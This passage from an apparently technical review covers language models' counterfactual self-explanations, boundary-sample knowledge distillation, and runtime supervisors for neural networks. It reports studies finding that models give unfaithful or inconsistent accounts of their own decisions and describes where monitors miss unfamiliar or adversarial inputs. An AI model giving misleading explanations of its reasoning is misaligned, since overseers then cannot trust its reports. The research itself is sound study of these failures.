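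The seven models were Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two versions of DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. One prompt asked only for a revision that would change the answer. The other asked for the smallest such revision, explained the distance measure, and told the model to choose a revision just across its own decision boundary. The table gives averages for all seven models and the results for o3, OpenAI's reasoning model.

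| Task | Valid, basic prompt | Excess distance | Valid, minimal prompt | Excess distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, average | 97% | 0.13 | 36% | 0.02 |
| Income, o3 | 100% | 0.16 | 50% | 0.02 |
| House prices, average | 96% | 0.36 | 20% | 0.03 |
| House prices, o3 | 100% | 0.42 | 40% | 0.01 |
| Heart disease, average | 98% | 0.36 | 27% | 0.02 |
| Heart disease, o3 | 100% | 0.50 | 32% | 0.02 |

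With the basic prompt, the models got nearly perfect validity by making drastic changes. When o3 had to change a house so that its price would be above $1.5 million, 46% of its answers were the largest house possible, with the most rooms and floors. Such an answer works wherever the boundary is, so it shows almost nothing about the boundary's location.

With the minimal prompt, most edits were too small to cross the model's decision boundary. If edits had landed equally often on either side of the boundary, about half would have been valid, but most results were well below that. The small excess distances overstate the models' accuracy, because they cover only valid edits, and a small edit is valid only if the input was already near the boundary. The models found a nearest counterfactual in 2.9% of cases with the basic prompt and 14.9% with the minimal one. Twenty rewordings of each prompt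 made little difference for Llama 3.3 70B.

Mayne and colleagues then tested whether unstable answers were the cause, since a model whose answers varied from one conversation to the next would have no stable boundary to report. They reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, and its answers changed only in a narrow band around the boundary. Of the invalid counterfactuals, 91.4% stayed invalid under all 50 wordings. This largely rules out instability as the cause, at least for this model on the simplest task.

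A model might also fail because it can't calculate the distances. When the researchers asked which of four houses was closest to a given one, the models without extended reasoning were right 58% to 72% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The reasoning models scored at least 98%, and o3 got every question right. Poor arithmetic could therefore contribute to the weaker models' failures but can't explain o3's.

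The remaining possible explanation is poor self-prediction, meaning that the model cannot reliably tell how it would answer a changed question. In 30 written chains of reasoning from the larger DeepSeek-R1 model, the researchers found no attempt to predict its own answers. The model instead reasoned about what makes houses expensive. A six-step plan that required it to predict its own answers raised validity only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and many of the predictions were wrong. Written reasoning is an imperfect record of how a model reaches an answer, but the plan's failure also suggests that poor self-prediction is the problem.

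### Newer models

Much stronger models have since replaced all seven. Size clearly helps with validity. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models on film reviews and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The share of valid edits rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size, and the largest models reached 87% to 94%. These models are also old now. The study measured how much of the text each edit preserved, but the smallest edit that would have worked was unknown.

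*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) tests newer models on an easier task, in which the model sees an edit and only has to say whether it would change its answer. In one mathematics problem, a short misleading statement changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten. Both models said the edit would make no difference. This failure was hand-picked, but across questions of this type, several frontier models beat a simple baseline by less than some smaller models did.

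The most favourable evidence comes from explanations in ordinary words. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on descriptions of patients, employees and similar cases. Other models had to predict the tested model's answer to a similar case, with and without its explanation of the first answer. The score is

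(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without),

so a rise from 80% to 86% scores 30%. The explanations achieved 11% to 37% of the possible gain, and they helped more than explanations written by other models that had given the same answer. But 5% to 15% of them led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men and cited a principle of not intervening. With the men and women swapped, it chose to swerve.

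*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) found no such advantage in self-knowledge. It asked models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, how often they would, for example, give in to a user's pushback. Even when a model was given the exact test questions, its predictions correlated with its behaviour at only 0.24. When the same model was asked about "capable AI agents in general", the correlation was 0.28. The two results are compatible, because a model's explanation of a decision it just made can carry information about similar cases even if the model predicts its general tendencies poorly.

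Zeng and colleagues used training to improve self-prediction in three families of open models, but they doubt that the models gained special access to their own workings. Training on a model's own decisions can also move the boundary that the model is learning to describe. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) warns that an edit recorded as changing the model's answer may stop changing it as training continues.

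None of these 2026 tests compares a model's edit with a known nearest one, so it is unclear whether newer models still overshoot as far as o3 did. A user can check whether a proposed counterfactual is valid by submitting it in a new conversation. To check that it is the nearest, the user would have to query the model on every closer input, which is feasible for 1,600 houses but not for free text.

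## Using boundary samples to train a student network

Knowledge distillation trains a small network, the student, to imitate the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. The student can then run on a phone or in a car, where the teacher would be too big or too slow. In the usual form of the method, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean introduced in 2015, the student trains on ordinary examples. Several groups have since tried to improve the method by using examples from near the teacher's decision boundary.

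### Ordinary distillation

A label identifies a photograph as a cat and gives no other information. A trained teacher also gives some probability to every other class, and these probabilities show which classes it treats as similar. Hinton called this information "dark knowledge", according to *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026). The probabilities of the wrong classes are usually tiny, so distillation first softens them by dividing every logit z by a number T, the temperature:

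pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

For example, suppose the teacher gives a photograph of a cat the logits 6, 3 and 0.

| Class | Logit | Probability, T = 1 | Probability, T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 6 | 95.0% | 66.5% |
| Dog | 3 | 4.7% | 24.5% |
| Car | 0 | 0.2% | 9.0% |

The student minimises a weighted sum of two cross-entropies. Braun, Mundt and Kersting (2023), in *Deep Classifier Mimicry without Data Access*, write it as

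L = λ₁·CE(y, p_student at T = 1) + λ₂·CE(p_teacher at T, p_student at T),

where y is the correct label and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance. A student with the logits 6, 0 and 3 gives "cat" the same probability as the teacher does, so the first term is 0.05 for both. But this student has "dog" and "car" the wrong way round. At T = 3 its second term is 0.99, while a student that matched the teacher would score 0.83, the lowest possible value. Only the second term penalises the student for treating the cat as more like a car than a dog.

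### Why boundary samples should help

Suppose inputs are single numbers and the teacher's boundary is at 5. If the student learns only the classes of the inputs 1 and 9, its boundary could be anywhere in the 8 units between them. The inputs 4.9 and 5.1 would narrow this range to 0.2 units.

In *Few-Shot Knowledge Distillation of LLMs With Counterfactual Explanations*, Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025) extend this reasoning to many dimensions. They assume that the training inputs come in pairs on opposite sides of the teacher's boundary, at most α apart, and that the student matches the teacher on both members of each pair. Both boundaries must then cross the short segment between the two inputs. If every point on either boundary is within ε of one of these crossings, every point on one boundary is within α + ε of the other. The condition on ε is hard to meet because a few hundred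 pairs leave most of a boundary in thousands of dimensions uncovered.

Their second argument is statistical. In logistic regression, a linear classifier that turns its score into a probability p, the information a labelled example gives about the weights is proportional to p(1 − p). This product is 0.25 at the boundary, where p is 0.5, but about 0.01 where p is 0.99. A boundary example therefore gives about as much information as 25 examples of which the teacher is 99% certain, if the inputs are otherwise similar.

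That argument applies to labels, but in distillation the student also receives the teacher's probabilities. Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022), in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, point out that a linear student can recover a linear teacher exactly from its scores at a few points. The classifier from the start of the report, with the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10, scores −10 at (0, 0), −7 at (1, 0) and −6 at (0, 1). All three points are in class B and none is on the boundary, but their scores determine both weights and the constant, so boundary samples would add nothing. They are more likely to help with a deep network, because its slope changes from place to place and scores far from the boundary give little information about where the boundary bends.

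### Moving training images across the boundary

The idea of using boundary samples for distillation goes back to Heo, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Knowledge Distillation with Adversarial Samples Supporting Decision Boundary*. Earlier researchers had changed the loss or made the student copy the teacher's hidden layers. Heo and colleagues changed the training samples, and as far as they knew they were the first to do so. For each batch of 256 training images, their method works as follows:

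1. **Choose the images.** Keep those that both the teacher and the student classify correctly. If there are more than 64, take the 64 on which the two networks' probabilities differ most.
2. **Choose a target class for each image.** Draw it at random from the wrong classes, in proportion to the teacher's probabilities. For the cat in the example, "dog" has a 95% chance and "car" 5%.
3. **Move the image towards that class.** Let G(x) be the teacher's logit for the original class minus its logit for the target class. Each step is x_new = x − η·(G(x) + ε)·∇G(x)/‖∇G(x)‖, with η = 0.3.
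4. **Stop just across the boundary.** Accept the image once the target class outscores the original one. Discard it if a third class outscores both, or if it has not crossed after ten steps.

The third step is a variation on DeepFool, which makes very large moves where the slope is very small. Here the length of each move depends only on the gap. Without the small constant ε, and with a slope of 1, each move would close 30% of the remaining gap, so the image would never reach the boundary. Adding ε pushes it across.

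The student then minimises

L = L_cls + α·L_KD + β·L_BS.

The first two terms are the same as in ordinary distillation, and L_BS is the distillation term calculated at the boundary samples. The temperature is 3 throughout. The weight α falls from 4 to 1 during training, while β falls from 2 to 0 by the three-quarter point, because using boundary samples until the end lowered accuracy.

The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over ten runs. The students are small residual networks, and the number in each name is the number of layers.

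| Images and student | No teacher | Ordinary distillation | With boundary samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-8 | 86.02 | 86.66 | 87.32 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-14 | 89.11 | 89.75 | 90.34 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 90.16 | 90.77 | 91.23 |
| ImageNet at 32 × 32 pixels, ResNet-8 | 31.94 | 32.43 | 32.69 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-10 | 50.68 | 52.35 | 52.99 |

On CIFAR-10, boundary samples roughly doubled the accuracy gain from having a teacher, but the gain without them was small. For ResNet-8, the extra 0.66 percentage points amount to 66 of the 10,000 test images. On TinyImageNet, two methods that copy the teacher's hidden layers reached higher accuracy (53.4% and 53.5%) than training with boundary samples.

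The advantage grew when Heo and colleagues cut the student's training data, in stages, to 20% of the CIFAR-10 images, while the benefit of the rival methods hardly changed. However, the teacher had trained on all the images, so it could pass on information about images the student never saw.

The position of the samples matters. With randomly altered images in place of the boundary samples, ResNet-8 reached only 86.73%, barely above ordinary distillation. Adversarial examples from DeepFool gave 86.95%, and those from the one-step method gave 87.06%. An off-the-shelf attack therefore provides up to 60% of the gain from boundary samples. Choosing either the images or the target classes at random reduced the gain by about a third.

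### Choosing real examples near the boundary

Recent work suggests that picking out real examples that already lie near the teacher's boundary, though simpler, produces a worse student when data are scarce. Kehelella and Dutta (2026), in *COFFEQA*, distilled language models that answer questions about a given passage. They sorted the training examples by how far the teacher's first choice for each token (a word or piece of a word) was ahead of its second, and trained students on 100 examples from each third. Students trained on the examples with the narrowest leads scored 66% for word overlap with the correct answers, while those trained on the other two groups scored 72% to 73%.

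One explanation is that the student is too small to use such examples. In *Medium-Difficulty Samples Constitute Smoothed Decision Boundary for Knowledge Distillation on Pruned Datasets*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that a student with limited capacity reproduces the teacher's features imperfectly, so its boundary drifts even if the training data trace the teacher's boundary well. According to *Distill on a Diet* (2026), their method ranks examples by the teacher's error and keeps a middle range.

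*When Less Data Favors Smaller Teachers* (2026) finds that hard examples work best when there is plenty of data, but medium ones work better as the amount of data shrinks. A plausible reason is that the student needs typical examples of each class before hard ones can refine the boundary. Careful selection may not be worth the effort, however. In *Distilling the Knowledge in Data Pruning* (2025), random subsets did as well as or better than those chosen by sophisticated methods when the student also learned from a teacher.

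This does not contradict the 2018 results, because Heo and colleagues added boundary samples to the ordinary images, whereas a student that trains only on hard examples no longer sees clear ones. They made the boundary samples from images that both networks already classified correctly.

### Pairs of texts on either side of the boundary

Hamman and colleagues applied the idea to language models that sort texts into two classes. They asked GPT-4o to reverse the label of a text with as few changes as possible, for instance by turning "I loved the movie" into "I hated the movie". They kept the new text only if the teacher's answer changed too. The student then trained on half as many original texts, each paired with its altered version. The table shows the student's accuracy in per cent for the smallest and largest training sets.

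| Texts | 8 originals | 4 pairs | 512 originals | 256 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 67.1 | 75.8 | 84.6 | 86.0 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 71.4 | 83.5 | 91.7 | 91.3 |
| Film review snippets (SST2) | 61.7 | 71.9 | 89.9 | 89.2 |
| Tweets (Sentiment140) | 58.0 | 62.9 | 80.2 | 78.4 |

With eight texts, these gains are far larger than those of 2018, but with 512 they have mostly disappeared. It is less clear that the boundary is responsible for them. GPT-4o is much more capable than the teacher, which has about 100 million parameters, so the student benefits from GPT-4o's knowledge of which words matter. The check on the teacher's answer shows only that the two texts are on opposite sides of the boundary. The statistical argument requires texts close to p = 0.5, and the teacher may be almost certain about both "loved" and "hated". That argument also assumes the student sees only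 labels, and when the researchers removed the teacher's probabilities to match this, most of the gain disappeared.

Kehelella and Dutta extended the pairs to free-form answers, where there is no fixed list of classes. For a given question, they define the boundary as the set of passages for which two particular answers are equally probable. GPT-4o mini rewrites a passage so that it supports a different name, place, date or number, and the student trains on both versions. With T5 models, this raised the average score from 66.4% to 69.3%. But the students in this comparison trained on the examples with the narrowest leads, which had proved the worst choice. Students trained on 100 easier examples scored 72% to 73%, higher than either figure. The pairs therefore help when the examples are badly chosen, but there is no evidence yet that they work better than choosing the examples well.

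### Distillation without the original data

Companies often release a trained network but not its training data. Braun and colleagues' method, CAKE (Contrastive Abductive Knowledge Extraction), makes substitute data from the teacher alone. It starts with images of random noise, gives each an arbitrary class, and adjusts the pixels to reduce a weighted sum of three quantities:

- the teacher's error on the assigned class, which pulls the image into that class;
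- the squared distance ‖f(xᵢ) − f(xⱼ)‖² between the teacher's logits for two images with different assigned classes, which pulls the classes together;
- the differences between neighbouring pixels, which are small in real images.

Two images with identical logits have the same predicted class, so the first two quantities can both be small only near the boundary. Random variation in the updates and a changing step size spread the images along the boundary. Without the second quantity, the images end up deep inside their classes, where the teacher is most confident. In a two-dimensional test with crescent-shaped classes, a student trained on such points learned a straight boundary that was wrong for the task.

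Braun and colleagues distilled a 34-layer network into an 18-layer one on CIFAR-10. The student reached 15.6% accuracy with the class error alone and 39.7% with the distance between logits added. The smoothness of real images had at least as large an effect, raising accuracy from 42.5% to 71.0% when added to all the other components. Using this smoothness requires knowing that the inputs are photographs, which is information about the data even if no photograph is available.

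In the main comparison, the CIFAR-10 student reached 78.9%, against 91.8% for its teacher. Ordinary distillation with the real images lost about one point. Braun and colleagues' claim that CAKE works with "little to no performance detriment" is true for handwritten digits (98.4%, against 98.8% with real data) but not for CIFAR-10 or Fashion-MNIST (76.5% against 89.7%). CAKE is still far better than DeepDream, an older method with equally few requirements, which reached 30.0% on CIFAR-10.

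Braun and colleagues warn that CAKE could also help someone copy a confidential network. It needs gradients from the teacher, so it doesn't work on a service that returns only outputs, but they expect that to change.

### Why the method fails for autoencoders

CAKE requires classes that can tie. An autoencoder outputs a reconstructed image instead of a class, so it has no boundary between outputs. Kina (2026), in *On the Failure of Boundary-Seeking Distillation in Bottlenecked Generative Architectures*, created artificial boundaries by sorting each pixel's brightness into four levels. A digit image has 784 pixels, so the autoencoder became 784 four-way classifiers, each with its own boundaries. An image on a boundary for one pixel is generally not on a boundary for the others.

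All 784 classifiers depend on the same 12 numbers, the compressed version of the image. CAKE assigns every pixel a random target level, and changing the 12 numbers to bring one pixel to its target often moves another away from its own. There are 4⁷⁸⁴ possible sets of targets, and the autoencoder can produce almost none of them.

Kina measured how well the student's digits overlapped with the teacher's, ignoring the background, on a scale from 0 to 1. CAKE scored 0.03, or 0.08 when the starting noise stayed within the normal pixel range. A much simpler method, which feeds noise through the teacher and trains the student to reproduce the teacher's outputs, scored 0.19.

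Kina concludes that seeking boundaries is "fundamentally ill-posed" for such networks. The experiment supports this for CAKE with independent random targets, but random targets can't be the whole problem, because the overlap fell below 0.01 when Kina paired unrelated noise with images that the teacher could produce. The experiment covers only one small autoencoder for digits, and even the best method copied it poorly.

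### What a student inherits

A student can learn behaviour from its teacher that is absent from its training data. Ojha and colleagues trained a teacher to ignore changes in colour, then distilled it into a student using images with their normal colours. The student gave the same answer to an image and its recoloured version 82.1% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a student trained without a teacher. Agreement was considerably lower when the teacher had not been trained to ignore colour, so the student had learned to do so from this particular teacher rather than from distillation in general.

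In another experiment, the teacher was trained on grey digits, digits on coloured backgrounds and digits pasted onto photographs, but the student was trained only on the grey ones. To compare their boundaries, the researchers drew planes that each passed through three images and measured how far the two networks' decision regions overlapped. For coloured digits, the overlap was 0.67 with distillation and 0.42 without. For digits on photographs, it was 0.59 with distillation and 0.47 without. Distillation also made the student more accurate on both kinds.

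The linear example suggests why, since scores at three points determine the classifier everywhere, including places with no training data. A deep student can form many more boundaries than a linear classifier, but matching the teacher's probabilities still restricts where its boundary can go.

A student can inherit its teacher's faults in the same way. Ojha and colleagues tested students on adversarial images made to fool a 50-layer teacher. The images fooled an independent 18-layer student 44.2% of the time and distilled students 48% to 52% of the time. Images made to fool an unrelated network worked about equally well on both kinds of student, so distillation had passed on the teacher's own weak points and not a general weakness. The effect is modest, and it disappeared when the teacher was a vision transformer, whose design is very different from the student's.

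The researchers also tested whether a student picks up its teacher's bias. They chose face photographs on which a student learned to classify gender about equally well for all races, then used distillation to train that student from a teacher that was more accurate overall but worse for one race. The student became more accurate overall but improved less for that race, although its training photographs had not changed.

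Checking the student's training data is therefore not enough to keep out the teacher's faults, and a rise in average accuracy can hide them. The student also needs to be tested on the kinds of input where the teacher fails. The same applies when developers use distillation to shape which requests a language model refuses. Boundary samples could make the problem worse because they are meant to help the student copy the teacher's boundary more exactly, including the parts that are in the wrong place, but Heo and colleagues did not test for this.

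### Splitting a network into parts

Another way to get smaller networks is to cut up a trained one. Engineers would like to verify or repair a network piece by piece, but this works only if the pieces together still make the same decisions. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, argue that test accuracy is a poor check, because two networks can have the same accuracy and different boundaries. They call a network decompositional if it can be split into components that meet three conditions:

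- near the boundary, the combined components disagree with the original on at most 10% of inputs;
- any two components have at most half of their combined units in common;
- each component is at least 30% smaller than the original.

They chose the percentages for their experiments. They counted an input as "near the boundary" if it was in the fifth of inputs with the smallest gap between the top two logits, though this gap is only a rough guide to distance.

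The SAVED method makes one component for each class. It generates boundary inputs with an adversarial attack followed by bisection, then learns which neurons to remove from each component, leaving the weights unchanged. BERT, a language model, passed when sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 topics. The components were half the size of the original model and disagreed with it on 5.2% of the low-gap inputs. BERT failed when sorting news articles into four topics, with 21% disagreement. Two image classifiers, a ResNet and a vision transformer, failed on CIFAR-10.

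The definition needs more than agreement, as the existing pruning method Wanda shows. Wanda kept disagreement on the encyclopedia task to 1%, but its components shared over 99% of their units, so it had in effect produced the same network 14 times.

Lee and colleagues conclude that language models largely preserve their boundaries when split and vision models do not. The evidence for this is weak, because the split succeeded on only one of two language tasks and all the vision results come from one dataset. Even in the successful case, the 10% limit applies to the components in combination, and the worst single component disagreed with the original on 51% of low-gap inputs. Verifying that component by itself would reveal little about how the original network behaves at that part of its boundary.

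## Supervisors that flag untrustworthy outputs

A neural network returns a class for every input, even an unsuitable one. For example, a digit classifier given a photograph of a shoe still returns a digit. A supervisor, also called a runtime monitor, runs alongside the network and flags outputs that the rest of the system should not rely on.

*Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2019) proposes a supervisor for neural networks in cars. The supervisor gives each input an anomaly score and compares it with a threshold. The score can come from the input, the network's internal activations or its outputs. If the score is above the threshold, the car stops using the network's answer and switches to a "safe track", which is software that uses no machine learning and that engineers can certify by conventional methods.

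The best response to an alarm depends on its cause. *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella, 2022) gives the example of a network that looks for cancer in ultrasound images. If the image shows an implant, which was rare in the training data, the system could ask a doctor. If the image is of a familiar kind but doesn't show enough to decide, the system can report a probability and let the patient choose further tests. If it is not an ultrasound image, the system should refuse to answer.

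### Ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs

An input x is truly ambiguous if P(c | x) > 0 for more than one class c, where P is the true probability of the class given the input. In simple tasks, this means that informed people would assign it more than one class. An input is out-of-distribution if the training data represent inputs of its kind too poorly for the network to have learned them. More training data can help with out-of-distribution inputs but cannot resolve true ambiguity, because a truly ambiguous input lacks the information needed to settle on one class.

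A clear image of a 7 can lie on the decision boundary of a poorly trained classifier, because the boundary depends on the particular network and ambiguity depends only on the task. Weiss and colleagues looked through the 300 MNIST test images with the most uncertain outputs and found only 18 that they considered possibly ambiguous.

An unfamiliar input can also be far from the boundary. Suppose the training data for the linear classifier g(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10 lie within 5 units of the point (2, 1). The point (40, 20) has a score of 190 and is 190/√(3² + 4²) = 38 units from the boundary, while the ordinary input (4, 2) is only 2 units away. A supervisor that measures only the margin would rate (40, 20) as much safer than (4, 2), although it is more than 40 units from the centre of the data. By contrast, the point (2, 1) is completely familiar but lies exactly on the boundary.

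*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) recommends judging supervisors by how well they detect wrong outputs, because a network can be right on an unfamiliar input and wrong on a familiar one. Many studies still test whether a supervisor can tell ordinary inputs from a chosen kind of difficult input. These studies usually measure this by AUROC, the probability that a random difficult input gets a higher anomaly score than a random ordinary one. A supervisor that separates the two kinds perfectly has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

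### Output confidence

The simplest anomaly score, 1 minus the network's highest class probability, requires no fitting and almost no computation. With two classes, the highest probability is 1/(1 + e^(−|g|)), so this score contains the same information as the difference between the logits. It therefore fails at (40, 20) just as the margin does. The highest probability is about 99.995% at (4, 2) and within one part in 10⁸⁰ of 100% at (40, 20).

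Henriksson and colleagues tested this score on a CIFAR-10 network with 91.9% accuracy, mixing the test images with an equal number from Tiny ImageNet. The AUROC was 0.857, but a threshold that rejected 5% of the CIFAR-10 images caught only 28% of the Tiny ImageNet images. To bring accuracy on the accepted images back to 91.9%, the supervisor had to reject about 77% of all images, although only half were outliers. The test was somewhat unfair because Tiny ImageNet includes some of the same kinds of animals and vehicles as CIFAR-10.

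Other supervisors in this family use the entropy of the probabilities (how evenly they are spread) or the gap between the two highest. Monte Carlo dropout runs the network several times with randomly chosen neurons switched off, and an ensemble runs several separately trained networks. Disagreement between the runs can serve as the anomaly score, but both methods need more computation.

### Stored activation patterns

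*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) describes a supervisor that compares the network's activations on a new input with its activations on the training images. After training, the supervisor records which neurons in a ReLU layer close to the output are on (1) or off (0) for each correctly classified training image, and stores these patterns in a separate set for each class. In use, it looks up the new input's pattern in the set for the predicted class and raises a warning if the pattern is missing.

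To avoid constant warnings, the supervisor also accepts patterns that differ from a stored one in at most γ neurons. If the only stored pattern is 001 and γ is 1, it accepts 001, 101, 011 and 000. The supervisor stores the patterns in a binary decision diagram, a compact data structure in which a lookup takes time proportional to the number of neurons. In practice, this works for up to about 200 neurons. For larger layers, the supervisor monitors only the neurons with the most influence on the output.

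They raise γ step by step on labelled validation images until a warning is reasonably likely to indicate an error. The table below gives the results on MNIST, where the network misclassified 1.19% of the images. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

| γ | Images that trigger a warning | Warnings that are errors | Errors that trigger a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.7% | 69% |
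| 1 | 2.01% | 21.9% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.7% | 16% |

Cheng and colleagues emphasise that warnings become more reliable as γ rises. But the supervisor also misses more errors, and at γ = 2 it misses five out of six. For stop signs in a German traffic sign collection, 54.5% of warnings at γ = 3 were for misclassified images. The published percentages are consistent with a test of 240 images, in which case this figure represents 6 of 11 warnings.

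They also point out that the supervisor gives a warning only when no sufficiently similar pattern occurred among the correctly classified training images of that class. This guarantee could make the supervisor easier to certify, but a warning doesn't show whether the output is wrong.

### Distance to the training data

Other supervisors directly measure how far an input is from the training data, usually in representation space. One method stores the activations for the training images and measures the distance from the input's activations to the k-th nearest of these. Another fits a normal distribution to the activations of each class and uses the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the spread of the data, so a deviation of 30 units in a direction where the standard deviation is 10 counts the same as 3 units where it is 1. Either method would flag (40, 20).

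An autoencoder can work similarly in input space, because an image that it rebuilds poorly is probably unlike its training images. Henriksson and colleagues trained a related model, which estimates how likely an image is, on 7,629 simulated pictures of motorway driving in sunshine. It separated them perfectly from foggy pictures and from pictures of city streets. Real weather is probably harder to detect, because the fog here was overlaid on the same simulated scenes.

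Ferreira and colleagues also question whether using one neural network to supervise another makes the system any safer. They note that two networks trained on the same data may learn different features, so an autoencoder could rebuild an image well even though the supervised network misreads it.

### Distance to the boundary

A boundary-based score can partly avoid the problem at (40, 20) by accounting for how far out the input lies. *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector* (Liu and Qin, 2023) does this with a score called fDBD. It uses the last hidden layer, where the boundary between any two classes is flat. For an input with activations z and predicted class i, the distance D(z, c) to the boundary with class c is therefore the difference between the two classes' logits divided by the length of the difference between their weight vectors. This is exact for the nearest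 class. For other classes it is a lower bound, because a third class may have a higher logit at the point where i and c tie. The score is the average of D(z, c) over all the other classes, divided by ‖z − μ‖, where μ is the mean of the training activations. The method treats a low score as a sign of an unfamiliar input.

The division is necessary because inputs far from the mean, familiar or not, also tend to be far from the boundaries. Liu and Qin found that familiar and unfamiliar images overlapped much less when compared at the same distance from the mean.

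If we treat the two inputs in the linear example as activations and set the mean μ to (2, 1), the ordinary point (4, 2) is 2 units from the boundary and 2.24 from the mean, so it scores 0.89. The point (−4.8, 8.6) is also 2 units from the boundary but 10.2 from the mean, so it scores only 0.20, and a suitable threshold would flag it. However, (40, 20) also scores 0.89 (38/42.5). The division removes its advantage over (4, 2), but the point still looks ordinary because it lies in the same direction from the mean. With only two classes, fDBD can detect inputs that stray parallel to the boundary but not ones that go too far in the direction of a class.

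Fitting fDBD requires only the mean of the training activations. Liu and Qin tested it on a CIFAR-10 network against four collections of unfamiliar images. The table gives averages, and the threshold for the third column is set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images.

| Score | AUROC | Unfamiliar images accepted | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 0.901 | 60.8% | 0.53 ms |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.870 | 36.4% | 2.83 ms |
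| Nearest neighbours | 0.942 | 33.7% | 1.95 ms |
| fDBD | 0.942 | 31.1% | 0.53 ms |

The advantage over nearest neighbours is mainly speed, which matters in a car. Even the best score here accepted almost a third of the unfamiliar images on average, and the rates varied widely between image sets. The Mahalanobis distance accepted 17% of the house numbers but 86% of the photographs of places, while fDBD accepted 23% and 47%.

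### Testing supervisors on ambiguous images

None of these tests includes ambiguous inputs, and ordinary test sets contain too few of them, so Weiss and colleagues built a generator called AmbiGuess. For each pair of classes, such as 3 and 8, it trains autoencoders on images of only those two classes, so that no third class interferes. Each autoencoder compresses an image to two numbers, and a second network, the discriminator, trains against it to push the two classes into separate clusters. If the clusters are centred on (−3, 0) and (3, 0), points near (0, 0) decode to images that combine features of both classes.

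The discriminator also estimates the probability of each class. For the test set, Weiss and colleagues kept only images for which the two probabilities differed by at most 0.25. They sampled most heavily where a small step changes the decoded image a lot, to get more variety. The process doesn't use the networks or supervisors under test, so it doesn't favour any of them.

As a check, they trained classifiers on a mixture of ordinary and generated images. On ambiguous digits, accuracy was 53%, close to a coin toss, but in 95% of cases the classifier's top two classes were the two that AmbiGuess had blended. The clothing images are less convincing because many look like one garment laid over another, which would rarely occur in reality. Weiss and colleagues left a thorough test with human viewers to future work.

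They then tested 16 supervisors on four kinds of difficult input:

- **ambiguous** images from AmbiGuess;
- **adversarial** images from four standard attacks;
- **corrupted** images, altered in ways that leave the class unchanged;
- **invalid** images, meaning clothes for the digit classifiers and digits for the clothing classifiers.

The classifiers' training data included ambiguous images but not the other three kinds. The table shows AUROC for four of the supervisors, with the digit result before the clothing result. The surprise score is the distance from the input to the nearest training example of the predicted class, divided by the distance from that example to the nearest training example of another class.

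| Supervisor | Ambiguous | Adversarial | Corrupted | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 0.96 / 0.91 | 0.79 / 0.61 | 0.78 / 0.71 | 0.79 / 0.73 |
| Surprise score | 0.48 / 0.31 | 0.93 / 0.85 | 0.87 / 0.85 | 0.98 / 0.90 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.31 / 0.32 | 0.94 / 0.86 | 0.87 / 0.83 | 0.98 / 0.95 |
| Autoencoder | 0.62 / 0.53 | 0.95 / 0.80 | 0.84 / 0.77 | 1.00 / 0.49 |

Output confidence worked best on ambiguous images but was mostly worse than the distance-based scores on other images. The Mahalanobis distance did worse than random guessing on ambiguous images, usually rating them as more normal than real images. This may be because generated images vary less than real ones. The autoencoder flagged every clothing image given to a digit classifier but could not flag digits given to a clothing classifier, presumably because an autoencoder that can rebuild clothes can also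 rebuild simpler shapes.

The results for output confidence on adversarial inputs depend heavily on the attack. An attack that stops just past the decision boundary produces low output confidence, which is easy to detect. A stronger attack can push the probability of the wrong class close to 100%.

Weiss and colleagues conclude that developers need several different supervisors, but they do not measure how many more ordinary inputs the combination would reject. If two supervisors each reject 5% of ordinary inputs, a system that responds to either alarm may reject up to 10%.

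### How the supervised network affects the supervisor

A supervisor that works for one version of a network may fail for the next. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2022), in *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*, trained four networks on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes through the data and saved a version after every tenth pass. They tested each version with three supervisors: the network's highest class probability and two refinements of it, ODIN and OpenMax. The outliers were 10,000 images from each of Tiny ImageNet, SVHN (house numbers) and random noise. The table gives the AUROC of the highest-probability score for the most accurate version of each network.

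| Network | Tiny ImageNet | SVHN | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| VGG16 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.33 |
| Wide ResNet-28 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Wide ResNet-40 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.84 |

On Tiny ImageNet, AUROC rose almost linearly with the network's accuracy. On SVHN only the worst results improved steadily, and on noise there was no clear pattern. The claim that better networks are easier to supervise is therefore well supported only for outliers that resemble the training data.

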